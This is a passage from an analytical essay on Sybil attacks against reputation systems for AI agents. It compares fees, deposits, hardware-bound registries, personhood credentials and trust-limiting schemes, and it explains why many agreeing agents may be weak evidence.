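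False reviews cost very little. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and someone wants to raise the average to *t* with ratings of 100. The number of false ratings needed is

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*), rounded up.

An agent with 12 ratings averaging 85 would need six false ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. At the median cost on Base of $0.0027 per rating, those six would cost less than two cents. Ten thousand false ratings would cost about $27 on Base and $550 on Ethereum. The current registry doesn't cap ratings at 100, so a single extreme rating can move an average to any level.

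### Fees and deposits

Raising the price of a name would make bulk registration less attractive, but Friedman and Resnick showed why a single fee works badly when some people are much richer than others. In their example, a tenth of the players leave each round, so an honest player stays for ten rounds on average and can expect at most about ten points. Cheating once gains an extra point. A wealthy player minds a given fee only a hundredth as much as a poor one does. To deter the wealthy player, the fee has to feel to them like losing one point. The same fee feels like losing 100 points to the poor player, who stays out because they can expect to gain only about ten.

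A flat fee on agents would exclude hobbyists, small charities and businesses in poor countries first. A fraudster who expected to take $1 million from travellers could treat $100,000 for domains as an ordinary expense.

Deposits are easier on honest operators, who eventually get the money back. At $50 a name, a fraudster with 10,000 names would tie up $500,000 and, at 5%, lose $25,000 a year in interest. But people without spare cash still couldn't join, and an uncaught fraudster would recover the whole deposit. Friedman and Resnick point out that deposits also need a central authority to decide who has misbehaved. A wrong decision could cost an honest operator its deposit.

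Xiong and colleagues recommend making influence cost more when more is at stake. A reviewer might put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes the review, or a review might count for more if the reviewer had paid the agent more. This would rule out a two-cent attack on a valuable agent, but it would also give rich customers more influence. An operator could also still pay its own agents through wallets it controls, losing only the transaction fees.

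### One chip for each agent

Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes making identities scarce by tying each one to a physical device. The latest draft, dated 27 October, accepts either a computer's built-in security chip or a separate security key. The manufacturer certifies a cryptographic key in each device. A registry records a fingerprint of the device and blocks its use for a second identity.

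The registry never lets a device register a second agent, even after the first has retired. Otherwise an operator could escape a bad record by registering the same chip again. The rule may penalize innocent people, since the buyer of a used laptop could not register a new agent with its chip if a previous owner had already done so. An agent's permanent identifier is a meaningless string, and a readable name, called a handle, is optional.

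The promise of one device per identity covers only these two kinds of hardware. Many agents run on rented cloud machines, whose virtual chips are software. Drake acknowledged in the May version that whoever runs the virtual machines could create as many of these chips as they liked. Agents with no hardware protection can still join under a lower label, and the May version suggested limiting them to 20 registrations an hour from each internet address. Honest operators that depend on cloud services would therefore start with less trust than those that own their machines.

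The scheme needs one registry for everyone, because two registries could each accept the same chip. In May, Drake allowed any domain owner to run a registry, but warned that a dishonest registry could issue several identities for one device. The October version has a single registry for real identities, and competing companies handle registrations. The scheme therefore depends on both the chip makers and the kind of authority that Douceur thought necessary.

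A wealthy operator could buy 10,000 security keys, and a company with 10,000 suitable office computers wouldn't have to buy anything. The registry counts devices rather than people or companies, so two devices could belong to the same party.

### One credential for each person

A personhood credential is meant to show that a distinct person stands behind an account or agent without revealing who that person is. Friedman and Resnick described an early form, which they called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. For a travel review site, it could work like this:

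1. A person creates a new key pair for use on that site.
2. Their software disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number. It signs the request with a key that the issuer already associates with the person's real identity.
3. The issuer checks that this person has never had a credential for the site, then signs the disguised key.
4. The person's software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the real public key.
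5. The site accepts the key because the issuer signed it.

The issuer knows that the person has a credential but not which one. It could guess by watching for a new key on the site soon after the person's request, so people should wait a random amount of time before using theirs.

If all of a person's agents used this credential, the site could let the person run 88 agents but count the agents' recommendations as one. Copying an agent and its credential would not add a vote. A person expelled for fraud could not return with a new credential, though they could return without one and face the resulting suspicion.

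The hardest part is ensuring that nobody gets two credentials. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for doing this and says that in practice it takes manual or in-person checks, which can be costly and slow. The issuer also has to find and cancel lost or stolen credentials. This would inconvenience honest users, and people without identity documents or a nearby office might be unable to enrol. Companies would need separate rules, because a company is not a person but may have good reason to run agents.

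A well-funded operator could pay people to enrol and hand over their keys. At an assumed $20 each, 10,000 credentials would cost $200,000. This would be harder to hide than buying domains because thousands of people would know, though some might not understand what they had sold. To the site, the credentials would appear to belong to 10,000 real people acting separately, even though one operator controlled them all.

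### Limiting what false names can take

Zhang and colleagues accept that operators will create false identities and try to limit the resulting losses. In AgentValve, each agent limits how much it will risk on others. Suppose the traveller's agent trusts Acme's agent up to $300, and Acme's agent trusts a Lisbon hotel's agent up to $200. The traveller's agent can then pay the hotel up to $200, even though the two have never dealt with each other. The system reserves that amount of trust until the traveller's agent reports the result, then makes it available again if the report is good or permanently removes it if the report is bad.

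If honest agents trust a fraudster's agents with a total of $20, they can't lose more than $20 to the whole group at that point, even if the fraudster creates 10,000 more agents that trust one another with millions. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit. Approving an ordinary payment cost about 4 to 21 cents.

This protection burdens honest new sellers, who have to buy a first link from an agent that the system assumes to be honest and can't receive large payments until others trust them. Somebody must choose those first trusted agents, so the system still depends on an authority at the start. A patient fraudster could also provide good service for months, wait for satisfied customers to raise their limits, and then cheat them all at once. The customers' losses would be capped only at those higher limits.

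### When many agents agree

Suppose an honest, competent agent would recommend a good hotel 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. One recommendation is then four times as likely if the hotel is good. Ten independent recommendations are about a million (4¹⁰) times as likely. If one honest operator issues a single judgement under ten names, the ten recommendations are only four times as likely. If the hotel's owner runs all ten agents, they will recommend it whether it is good or bad, so their agreement is no evidence of its quality.

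Honest operators may not be independent either. If ten companies ran the same model and had it read the same web pages, their agents would tend to make the same mistakes. Even a perfect personhood credential would not reveal this, because it shows only that different people operate the agents.

A traveller who sees 200 agents with unfamiliar names agree should therefore treat them as one unfamiliar opinion unless there is evidence that they have separate operators. On Moltbook, a dozen owners with the average number of agents each could have supplied more than a thousand that agreed. Different domains are weak evidence of separate operators, while checked company identities or personhood credentials are better evidence. A recommendation from one agent the traveller already knows, whose operator has nothing to gain from the booking, may be more useful than all 200.
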